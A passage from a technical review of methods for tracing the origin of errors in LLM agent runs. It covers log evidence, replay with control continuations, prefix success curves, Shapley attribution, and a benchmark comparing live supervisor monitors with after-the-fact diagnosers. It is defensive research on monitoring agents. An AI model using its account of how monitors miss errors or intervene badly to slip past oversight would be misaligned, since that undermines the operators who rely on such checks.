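All these methods assume that the log contains the evidence. What an investigator can find out about the revenue run depends on what the pipeline stored:

| What is left | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Messages, tool results and the exact input of each agent | The search agent had 40 million in front of it and wrote 400 million |
| Messages and tool results | The summary contradicts the report, but perhaps the search agent received only part of the report |
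| Messages only | The 400 million first appears at step 3, but the report may have been wrong |
| The e-mail only | The share is wrong, if someone knows the right one |

The repair depends on whether the search agent misread the report or the report itself was wrong. Making the agent quote its sources helps only if it misread the report. If the report was wrong, the pipeline needs a second source. Fetching the report again doesn't always show which error occurred, since a web page may have changed after the run.

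Accuracy can depend heavily on the evidence available. When Qi and colleagues replaced TRAJDEBUG's summaries of earlier steps with simple truncation, which cuts off part of a long log, its accuracy on customer-service tasks fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. The same model reached 42.8% with a truncated log and a single prompt. TRAJDEBUG probably did worse because it drops every accusation that it can't support with two quotations. When the contradicting passage is missing, it discards the right answer along with the wrong ones, whereas a single prompt lets the model guess.

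If the record doesn't show which agent wrote what, a watermark can supply some of that information. While an agent writes, its model uses certain words slightly more often according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can later test a text for that pattern. If each agent has a different key, an investigator could work out which agent wrote each part of a longer document. A single figure is too short for this test, and if the writer rephrases the search agent's summary, the new text carries the writer's pattern. A watermark also doesn't show whether the text is true, so it would identify the search agent in the same way if the summary had given the revenue as 40 million.

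## Testing a suspected origin by replaying the run

When a person or an LLM reads the revenue run and names step 3 as the decisive error, they are predicting that the client would have received the right market share if the search agent had written 40 million. Nobody has observed that corrected run, and the prediction may be wrong. For example, the analyst might have misread the size of the market anyway. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that researchers often define a cause by what would have happened after a correction, but then estimate this from the log. Replay tests the prediction by making the correction and letting the agents run again.

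### The replay procedure

To test step 3, an investigator would:

1. Restore the run to the end of step 2, including every agent's context and the state of all files, databases and tools.
2. Insert a summary that gives the revenue as 40 million and is otherwise identical to the original.
3. Let the same agents continue from there several times, and count how often the e-mail is right.
4. Restore the same state again, insert the original summary with 400 million, and let the agents continue equally often.
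5. Compare the two success rates.

The continuations from the original summary are a control, because agents rarely behave identically twice and the analyst may happen to check the annual report the second time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also scores a diagnosis by the difference between the success rates of two sets of continuations.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a replay system for teams of agents. It records every request to a model or tool and its response. To replay a run, it restarts the team from the beginning, checks each request against the record and returns the recorded response. From the chosen step on, the models and tools respond live. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, instead stores a checkpoint right after an error and checks the restored state before the agent acts. A simulated user then responds to what the agent writes,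 since the user's recorded replies may no longer fit.

Luan and colleagues also show why a single successful rerun proves little. They repeated 54 successful runs by teams of web agents three times each with the same settings, including a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. A failed run can likewise succeed by chance when it is repeated.

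In one failed run, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. The benchmark accepted a complete rerun's answer of 30%, even though this figure was unsupported and the agents reported relying on general weather patterns.

Across 536 failures of every kind, up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9%. A single replay from a step that a monitor flagged as suspicious, with an instruction matched to the symptom, repaired 20.2%. Replaying from a random step without that instruction repaired 3.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much came from the instruction.

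### How many continuations a test needs

Suppose 4 of 5 continuations succeed with the corrected summary and 1 of 5 with the original. The difference is 60 points, and the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{5}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{5}}\approx0.50$$

or 50 points either way. The interval runs from 10 to 110 points, and since no difference can exceed 100, the approximation is clearly rough at this size. An exact calculation is less favourable. If the correction made no difference and five of the ten continuations succeeded, at least four of those five would fall in the corrected group by chance in 26 of 252 equally likely arrangements, or 10%. The result supports step 3 as the origin but doesn't settle it.

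With the same success rates, 31 continuations on each side would reduce the margin of error to 20 percentage points, and 123 would reduce it to 10. False positives also accumulate when every step is tested, as a monitor's false alarms do over a run.

### Weaknesses of the decisive-error definition

Replay exposes a problem with Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition of a decisive error, which assumes that all later steps are right once the wrong one is corrected. Taken literally, it means that correcting the first mistake always saves a run that is still solvable, because the steps before it were right and the later ones are assumed to be. The earliest decisive error would then be the first mistake, even if an agent repaired it one step later.

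In the example where the analyst catches the extra zero but the writer types 14%, the literal definition gives step 3, although the failure came from step 5. The human annotators avoided this by looking for the most serious mistake, a criterion that isn't in the formula.

AgentHallu's definition lets the agents continue on their own, but it doesn't account for results that vary between continuations. If 40% of continuations from a given step succeed, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 92%. If one success is enough, step 1 of the revenue run will probably count as decisive. That step is already correct, so replacing it with a correct version changes nothing, but continuing from there gives the search agent another chance to copy the figure correctly. Since the definition selects the earliest decisive step, running more continuations makes it more likely to select a step near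 the start. Counting only steps that contain a mistake would exclude step 1, but a harmless early mistake could still qualify.

*CORRECT* (2025) describes decisive errors as making success impossible, but its formula only requires that correcting the error would have changed the outcome. The 400 million figure meets that condition, yet success was still possible because the analyst could have opened the annual report. Rahman and colleagues likewise define a mistake as leading away from every path to a solution, but they also count runs that succeeded after a mistake.

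### A success probability for every prefix

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. The value of a prefix is the chance that the same agent will succeed if it continues from there with its remaining step budget:

$$V_t=\Pr(\text{success}\mid\tau_{1:t}),\qquad \Delta_t=V_{t-1}-V_t$$

$V_0$ is the chance of success before the first step, and $\Delta_t$ is the amount lost at step $t$. In a failed run the value ends at zero, so the losses add up to $V_0$. With invented values, the revenue run could look like this:

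| After step | Value $V_t$ | Loss $\Delta_t$ | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.80 | | |
| 1, plan | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 2, annual report | 0.85 | −0.05 | −6% |
| 3, summary | 0.30 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 4, market share | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 5, draft | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 6, e-mail | 0 | 0.05 | 6% |

Retrieving the report slightly raises the run's chance of success, and the summary causes most of the drop. The analyst and the writer also lower the chance somewhat, because each could have checked the figure and didn't.

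Shen and colleagues measured such curves for two coding agents that fix software bugs. Each agent worked alone, and the results cover failures of every kind. The figures below are for the stronger agent, which succeeded in 68% of its attempts. The researchers chose 47 of its failed runs, all on tasks it solved in two to six of eight attempts. The procedure first starts eight continuations at regular points along the run, then narrows down the largest drop and adds continuations around it. Each curve took 331 continuations on average.

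In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In one of these, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program, and successful continuations then fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32. In the other 30 runs, the value declined over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, usually when the agent was only reading files.

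Finding the exact step is difficult even with this many continuations. When Shen and colleagues simulated the procedure on their measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop in only 28% of attempts. They consider the point of no return more reliable, which is the first step from which they can say with 95% confidence that the value stays below 15%. Even when none of 24 continuations succeeds, the upper limit is about 10%, so the run could still succeed.

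### How readers' labels compare with the curves

Shen and colleagues asked four LLM judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5, to name the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' rules. They then measured the success rate just before and just after 95 of the labelled steps. It didn't fall at 64 of them, and it fell by at least 20 points at only 4. The two GPT-6 judges also each found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator found one in only 1 of 10, but the success rate also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers tested from this annotator's labels.

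Many of these measurements used only 16 continuations on each side, so some real losses will have gone undetected. If the true success rate fell from 30% to 20%, samples of that size would show no fall about a third of the time. But that noise is too small to explain why so few labels coincided with a large drop.

The labels and the curves also measure different things. Suppose the search agent adds a zero in 90% of runs and the other agents make no mistakes. The value before step 3 is then 10%, and the wrong summary reduces it to zero, a loss of only 10 points, but correcting the summary would raise the success rate from zero to 100%. The drop in prefix value is small for a habitual hallucination because it compares the step with what the agent usually does. To find the origin of such a hallucination, an investigator also needs the corrected continuations from the replay procedure.

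The curves are better suited to deciding when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues restart once a new attempt, limited to the steps that remain, is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They estimate that this rule would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

The comparison favours the curves because it counts the judges' false alarms against them but assumes that the curve-based rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. In a direct test on failed runs, 39% of 240 real restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

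### Resampling steps and dividing responsibility

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests steps without anyone needing to know the correct action. The tool keeps everything before a step unchanged, lets the same model take that step again, and continues the run to the end many times. It can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the context or swap the model.

Resampling step $k$ measures $V_{k-1}$. By the table above, resampling step 3 would succeed 85% of the time, but about 80% of continuations from step 1 would also succeed, because they too give the search agent another try at the summary. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect and calls it the point of commitment.

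If the analyst can never see the annual report, the rule correctly selects step 3. But in the table, resampling step 4 still saves 30% of runs, and resampling step 5 saves 10%. With enough continuations, both effects become detectable, and the rule selects a later step. It finds the last realistic chance to save the run, which is useful for deciding where to place a check, but that chance may come well after the origin.

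Two steps can also cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if the search agent adds a zero and a reviewer approves the summary without checking it. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Here, a step "joins" when the tool keeps its recorded action instead of resampling it. If each resampled step goes wrong 30% of the time, the probability of failure is:

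- $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ if the tool resamples both steps,
- $0.30$ if it keeps one recorded mistake,
- $1$ if it keeps both.

The step that joins first adds 0.21 and the one that joins second adds 0.70. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so its share is $(0.21+0.70)/2=0.455$. The two shares sum to the total increase of 0.91. In a simulated case with these probabilities, Shah estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Resampling each step alone would assign 0.70 to each, for a sum of 1.40, which is more than the total increase.

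Six steps have 720 possible orders, so the tool tests only a random sample of them. Shah has validated the method only on simulated cases with a known cause, so how well it works on real teams is still unknown.

### When one correction is not enough

An operator can't tell from equal Shapley shares whether to repair one step or both. In the example with the reviewer, correcting either step prevents the failure. If either mistake alone had been enough to make the run fail, both steps would need correcting, and their shares would again be equal, at 0.245 each.

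For example, suppose a second search agent looks up the size of the market in parallel and reports 2 billion euros instead of 1 billion. With both errors, the analyst calculates a share of 20%. Correcting only the revenue gives 2%, and correcting only the market size gives 40%. The analyst reaches the true 4% only with both corrections, so testing one step at a time would wrongly rule out both agents as origins of the error.

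Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for every smallest set of corrections that saves a run. Let $h(S)$ be 1 if the run succeeds after correcting the messages in the set $S$, and 0 otherwise. The minimal repair family is

$$\mathcal F=\{S \mid h(S)=1 \;\wedge\; h(T)=0 \text{ for every } T\subsetneq S\}$$

For two messages $u$ and $v$, the family $\{\{u,v\}\}$ means that both need correcting, while $\{\{u\},\{v\}\}$ means that either correction is enough.

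Their method uses a graph of which messages influenced which to discard messages that can't have affected the failure, then tests the rest one at a time. It then tests pairs of messages from different agents if neither message influenced the other and both feed into a later step. In 90 simulated cases, it found the complete family every time, using 25.3 replays on average, compared with 56.3 for testing every message and pair. It also succeeded in all 24 cases where the researchers corrupted one or two numbers in the work of a real team of four small LLM agents. An LLM that only read the log found none of the families that required two corrections.

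These conditions are favourable because the researchers had the correct version of every corrupted message. The method also depends on a complete graph. When they hid 10% of the graph's connections, the share of families the method recovered fell from 100% to 55%.

The method also doesn't test pairs in which one message influenced the other. In the original revenue run, each step builds on the one before. If the writer had also put the wrong company name in the e-mail, the run would need corrections at steps 3 and 5, and the method would not find that pair.

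### Replaying hallucinations in scientific answers

*Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies replay specifically to hallucinations. The agent under test answered 346 questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. A team of agents diagnoses each failure, but the tested agent works alone with its tools, so the study doesn't cover errors that pass between agents.

The diagnosis has three stages:

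1. **Abduction:** A validator extracts the claims from each step and checks them against the literature and the web. It lists the claims that several independent sources refute, with a correction for each.
2. **Intervention:** A planner chooses one or more of these claims and replaces them with the corrections, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. **Prediction:** The original agent resumes from the edited step with its earlier context intact. If its answer is now right, the system certifies the selected claims as the root cause. If not, the planner tries other claims until it runs out of attempts.

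This repaired 65 of the 141 failures, or 46%. In the most common type of failure, the agent found the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer. The method repaired 33 of these 68 cases, compared with 13 of the 36 that rested on a false fact. Feng and colleagues suggest that false facts are harder to repair because later steps build on them and amplify them. That is plausible, but the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it may be due to chance.

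The procedure also certifies too readily, because it doesn't include continuations from the unchanged step for comparison. If an irrelevant edit were followed by a right answer 15% of the time, at least one of four attempts would succeed in 48% of cases. Corrections can also reveal the answer, particularly when the error is in the last inference. The 65 repairs show that the edited runs can succeed, but not how often the selected claim had caused the failure.

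### What replay needs

Replay requires tools that an investigator can return to an earlier state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed 71 failed runs of a single agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared the printed output, database changes and final test result with those of the original runs. At first, 42 runs matched on all three, but 68 matched when they reset the random-number generator before every interaction. Most of the mismatches were in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When they compared only databases and test results, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 with it.

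Two reconstructions can pass every check and still behave differently, as happened in one AppWorld run. Liu and Lu ran the same short program in both. It logged out of the current session and tried to use a token from an earlier login. One reconstruction accepted the token and let the program add to a playlist, while the other rejected it. An agent could therefore have failed from one state and succeeded from the other for reasons unrelated to the step under test.

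A related problem is that a restored run can draw different random numbers from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state all behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include how many random numbers the original run had already used, so every copy started at the same wrong place in the sequence. Saving that count removed all the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have missed the error if they had compared the copies only with each other.

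Hosted models are harder to control. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one provider identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. Without identical responses, an investigator can't establish exactly what would have happened in one particular run, but can still compare success rates between two groups of continuations if both groups start from equivalent states and are large enough.

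The replacement must also correct the error without adding any other help. If the new summary gives the figure as "40 million" but also includes a warning to check the market size, a better result may come from the warning. Someone also has to know the right figure. An open-ended step, such as a plan, may have many correct replacements with different chances of success.

Finally, a replay must not affect the outside world. Five continuations on each side of the revenue test could send the client ten e-mails, so the investigator needs a mail tool that only records what the agent would have sent. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. If an action can't be undone, the investigator must either simulate it or stop the replay before it happens.

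Live websites complicate replay even when agents only read them. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access but could still reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs exactly.

### A standard for causal claims

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with an executed test. The test starts from a frozen state in the middle of a run, changes only the part of the history that the claim names, and lets the same agent continue. They distinguish four kinds of change:

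| Change | What it could look like in the revenue run |
|---|---|
| Healed history | The analyst receives 40 million instead of 400 million |
| Provenance swap | The same wrong summary appears to come from the user or a tool |
| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the summary |
| Counterfactual injection | The investigator puts 400 million into a run that was sound |

A provenance swap could show whether the analyst accepted the figure because of who supplied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematics and logic in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared as their own thought.

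Changing only the message history can create a situation that would never occur in a real run. If the search agent has already saved the wrong figure of 400 million in a shared spreadsheet, correcting only its message leaves the analyst with two conflicting figures. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to restore the state from before the error or correct the spreadsheet as well.

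The standard also requires a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with an unedited history. For claims about one particular run, the investigator controls the randomness and reports how often the restored runs behave identically to the reference run. For claims about success rates, the investigator must show in the certificate that the success rates of restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin set in advance.

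Replaying every failure may take too many resources, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept a less demanding estimator, such as an LLM that reads logs, if someone has validated it on representative failures whose causes were tested by replay. They found no reports of a measured certificate for any of the replay methods they reviewed, and they don't apply the full standard in their own two experiments either.

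## How live and after-the-fact detection compare on the same runs

Post-hoc attribution can use more of the run than a live monitor can, and it usually starts from the knowledge that the run failed, so it should do better. Published scores don't show by how much. AgentForesight-7B, a monitor, identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs, and TRAJDEBUG, which analyzes finished trajectories, averaged 34.1%, but they were tested on different runs, with different models and labels.

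### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Four things have to be the same on both sides:

- the runs, since errors are easier to find in short ones;
- the model, with the same training and the same amount of reasoning;
- the permitted action, since a method that may change any step has more ways to succeed than one that may only replace an e-mail;
- the score, since agreeing with a label and rescuing a run are different achievements.

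A post-hoc reader should have more information than a live one, because it knows the outcome and sees the steps that came after the error. But a reader can't always tell from a complete log whether the run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, gave the full transcripts of 660 customer-service runs to an LLM, Mistral-Small-24B, and asked whether each run had failed. It called 99% of them failures, although 64 had succeeded. The probabilities behind its verdicts didn't separate failed runs from successful ones either (AUROC 0.433). Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

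An experiment could therefore measure the two advantages separately, for example by telling a monitor that the run it is watching will fail. Neither the prompt comparison on AgentHallu nor the comparison of AgentForesight-7B with AgentDebug-7B did this.

### One set of failures, two roles

The benchmark *ReplayRCA* comes closest to meeting the four conditions. It has the same models diagnose and supervise the same failed runs, and it scores both roles by replay.

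The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer. A single agent, the worker, reads policies, tickets and orders, and can issue refunds, cancel orders, send e-mails and adjust stock. In a typical task, it has to work out what a customer is owed for late deliveries. The right amount depends on facts that are easy to miss, for example that one of two policies is outdated, that two customers share a name, or that a memo with an innocuous title changes the promised delivery dates. A program, not an LLM, judges the outcome by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one, to the cent.

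The researchers kept only failures that the worker couldn't easily avoid. A failed run qualified if the worker failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps.

| | Diagnoser | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The whole run | The run so far and the irreversible action that the worker is about to take |
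| What it knows about the outcome | That the run failed, but not why | Nothing; 25 of its 87 runs are successes |
| What it may do | Replace the action at any one step | Replace one irreversible action per run |
| How often it decides | Once | At every checkpoint until it intervenes |

A checkpoint comes before every refund, cancellation, e-mail and stock adjustment, and before the worker declares the task complete. A run has 17 checkpoints on average. The replacement can be any tool call, including one that makes the worker read a document. The system discards or truncates free text in the replacement, so neither the diagnoser nor the supervisor can explain anything to the worker.

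The permitted action is thus the only condition the benchmark doesn't fully meet. In the revenue run, a diagnoser could replace the summary at step 3. A supervisor could first intervene at step 6, when the pipeline is about to send the e-mail. The supervisor could still send a corrected e-mail or have the mail agent open the annual report, but the 400 million figure would already be in the context.

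### A score that subtracts luck

To score a diagnosis, the researchers use replay with a control. From the moment before the chosen step, the same worker continues five times after the proposed action $a'$ and five times after its own original action $a$. If $S(x)$ is the share of continuations that succeed after action $x$, the score in points is

$$100\times\bigl(S(a')-S(a)\bigr)$$

The control matters even for these persistent failures, because 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when the researchers replayed the worker's own action at a random step.

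A supervisor's net score for a run is the same quantity, minus 5 points if it intervened, whether or not it needed to. A supervisor that never intervenes scores zero. The penalty represents the disruption caused by interrupting a run, so an intervention is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 points.

One run shows how sensitive the score is to the choice of step and action. A customer called Louis Michel had asked for compensation. The worker issued a series of refunds, the last at step 42, e-mailed him at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checking program faulted only the e-mail, as missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run:

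| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up order O-53716 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up order O-13801 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

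The model that chose step 42 was only one step away from the majority's choice, but it changed a refund that the program had not flagged as wrong, and every continuation failed. With the original refund in place, the worker finished the task correctly three times out of five. Scores for single runs are rough, because even if an action made no difference, a split of three successes to none in its favour would occur about 8% of the time.

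Two of the three lookups at step 34, nine steps before the faulty e-mail, also earned +60. Any change that rescues the run earns points, wherever the trouble started. In the revenue run, replacing the summary at step 3 and making the analyst reopen the annual report at step 4 might score equally well, although only step 3 is the origin. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a repair, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find the origin of a hallucination.

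### Results for diagnosers and supervisors

Across the 62 failures, the best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. For five of the failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation.

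The benefit of more reasoning depended on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15.2 points higher at maximum effort than at the setting below, almost as much as the 19 points between first and last place. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points between medium and maximum effort, which may be chance. The ranking also depended on the scoring method. GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth if the researchers had scored each model by how often it named the step that most other models named.

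Five models worked as supervisors, and four of them had also been diagnosers. The diagnosis and supervision columns cover the same 62 failures and leave out the 5-point deduction. The net score covers all 87 runs and includes the deduction.

| Model | Diagnosis | Supervision | Difference | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
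| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | – | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing runs afterwards but the weakest at supervising them live. It scored 14.5 points lower live (p = 0.002), the only one of the four gaps that is clearly more than chance, even after correction for four comparisons. On average, the four models scored about 4 points lower live, a smaller drop than might be expected given that a live supervisor knows neither the outcome nor the later steps.

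That average probably understates the value of hindsight. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit its output limit before answering on seven of the 62 diagnoses, and each of those scored zero. It averaged +53.1 on the other 55. If it had done equally well on all 62, its gap would have been nearly 8 points instead of 1.6.

The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs and, except for GPT-6 Luna, in at most 3 of the 25 successful ones. Recognising that something was wrong was therefore not their main difficulty. Because GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run, its low score must come from when it intervened and what it did.

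This supervisor tended to intervene too early and too gently. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs, it acted before the step it named in its own diagnosis of the same run. A worker that has read the right document can still make the same mistake, and by then the supervisor has used its only intervention. A diagnoser doesn't face this problem because it can see which action went wrong before it chooses.

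The restriction to checkpoints explains little of the gap. In 90% of its diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step where it could also have acted as a supervisor, and these diagnoses averaged +48.2. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote only about 1,000 tokens per checkpoint, against 5,900 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8,700 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna wrote fewer than 1,800 and showed no clear gap. A supervisor that could intervene several times might lose less by acting early, but the researchers didn't test this.

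### False alarms and recognisable workers

The false alarms did almost no harm. On the successful runs, the supervisors' interventions changed the success rate by 0 to +0.8 points, and 0.8 points is one continuation out of 125. In most of these interventions, the supervisor replaced the worker's refund or e-mail with its own, and the worker still went on to complete the task.

In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, between 19% and 31% of the sound runs that the system interrupted went on to fail. The difference is probably partly because the researchers selected successful runs for *ReplayRCA* only if the worker succeeded again in at least 80% of replays, which made these runs unusually hard to break. The harmless false alarms are therefore little reassurance for an operator whose agents succeed by a narrow margin.

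The low number of false alarms may also reflect which model did the work rather than the supervisor's ability to find mistakes. All the failing runs came from three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 successful ones came from a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor that recognised Qwen's style could have left its runs alone and interrupted all the others without finding any mistakes.

To check, the researchers added six successful runs by the weaker workers and showed them to four of the five supervisors. If the supervisors were judging by style, they should have raised more false alarms on the weaker workers' successes than on Qwen's. Instead they raised fewer, in 5 of 59 cases (8%) for the weaker workers and 16 of 90 (18%) for Qwen. The 59 cases come from only 13 runs, so a small effect is still possible, but recognizing the workers' style is unlikely to explain the supervisors' scores.

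### How much of this applies to hallucinations in teams

Every worker in OpsWorld acts alone, so these results don't show how a supervisor handles a false claim that passes from one agent to another. The failures also lack variety. One worker produced 41 of the 62, and all of them come from two kinds of task, compensation for late deliveries and product recalls.

The failures include both procedural mistakes and hallucinations, and the researchers didn't label which was which. Forgetting an e-mail involves no false claim, but a wrong refund may result from one, such as a misread delivery date. One comparison comes close to separating them. In 33 of the failed runs, part of the evidence was in images, such as handwritten delivery slips. In 17 of these, the worker never opened an image, and the diagnosers' corrections averaged +50.2 points, since they often only had to make the worker look.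 In the other 16, the worker had looked, and the corrections averaged +27.6 points.

The extra zero in the revenue run resembles the second group, because the search agent had opened the annual report before it misstated the figure. If the pattern carries over, fixing a misreading takes more than sending the agent back to the source. But the two groups differ in other ways, and a worker that looked at the images didn't necessarily misread them.

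### Always blaming the last step

A method can score well at attribution without reading the runs if the labels follow a pattern. Naagarajan and Streif tested the simplest such method, which always names the last step. On three groups of failed runs, it was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, more often than any method they tested that did read the runs.

This rule succeeds because of how the labels were defined. The agents handled airline and retail requests in $\tau$-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program marked the decisive step as the first database change that put the correct final state out of reach. Most failed runs contained no such change because the agent had stopped before the task was done. The label then went to the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. Some runs also had only one step, so any rule would have been correct.

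An LLM that reads such a run may reasonably blame an earlier step, such as when the agent misunderstood the request. When the researchers told Mistral-Small-24B that the step where the agent gives up counts as decisive, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. Most of its apparent errors there had come from a different definition of "decisive".

*ReplayRCA* attributes the range of 67% to 96% to existing benchmarks in general, which overstates it. All three groups belong to the collection that Naagarajan and Streif built themselves. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind was right in only 12% of the Magentic-One runs, by naming the last step, and 16% of the short runs, by naming the first. They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best such rule:

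$$L=\text{step accuracy of the method}-\text{step accuracy of the best position rule}$$

GPT-4o's 13.5% on the short Who&When runs is lower than the score from always naming the first step. Claude Opus 4.6's 46.8% is about 31 points above that score, so this shortcut doesn't explain the progress of newer models on the benchmark.

The rule loses most of its advantage when checked by replay. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66, and the rule did little better than chance on those. It would also fail on the revenue run, where it would attribute the error to the mail agent for sending what the writer had drafted.

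*ReplayRCA* tested the shortcut differently. It made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step of every failed run but let the model choose the replacement action freely. The model's score fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1 (p = 0.004), so always choosing the last step is a handicap when the score depends on rescuing the run.

But a late correction can still achieve a lot, since +28.1 is over 60% of the model's normal score. The last step is usually the one where the worker declares the task complete, and replacing it gives the worker a chance to do something it had forgotten. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because a single action was missing at the end. Replacing that step lets the worker send a forgotten e-mail, but it can't correct one that has already gone out with the wrong market share.

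### How much of a run a monitor needs to see

Comparing a supervisor with a diagnoser changes several things at once. A cleaner way to measure the value of later evidence is to give the same method a quarter of a run, then half, then three quarters, then all of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, did this as part of a benchmark that covers auditing before, during and after a run. The available record limits what anyone can find out at each point:

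| Time | Available record | Questions it can answer | In the revenue run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Each agent's task, tools and permissions | Does an agent have more access than it needs? | Can the search agent send e-mails? |
| During | The prefix | Is the run likely to fail? Has an error just occurred? | Does the summary match the report? |
| After | The whole trajectory | Did the run fail, at which step, and through what kind of error? | Where did the extra zero come from? |

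An audit before the run can't find a hallucination that doesn't exist yet, but it can limit the damage by taking away permissions. An audit can also score well by using a shortcut. In one of the six sources of test data, the tool the agent needed was always listed first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest scored perfectly without reading any names.

The comparison of prefixes used 376 runs by coding agents from SWE-Gym, half of which had failed, and 660 customer-service runs from $\tau$-bench, of which 363 had failed. The methods predict failure from the length of the run, event counts and the pattern of dependencies between steps. They don't use the text the agents wrote, so they couldn't detect an error such as an extra zero. The scores are AUROC values.

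| SWE-Gym | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and event counts, straight line | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.655 |
| The same, with dependencies | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Length, flexible curve | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| The same, with dependencies | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| All features | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.814 |

| $\tau$-bench | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
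|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and event counts, straight line | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| The same, with dependencies | 0.625 | 0.617 | 0.639 | 0.662 |
| Length, flexible curve | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.629 |
| The same, with dependencies | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.652 | 0.674 |
| All features | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.643 | 0.665 |

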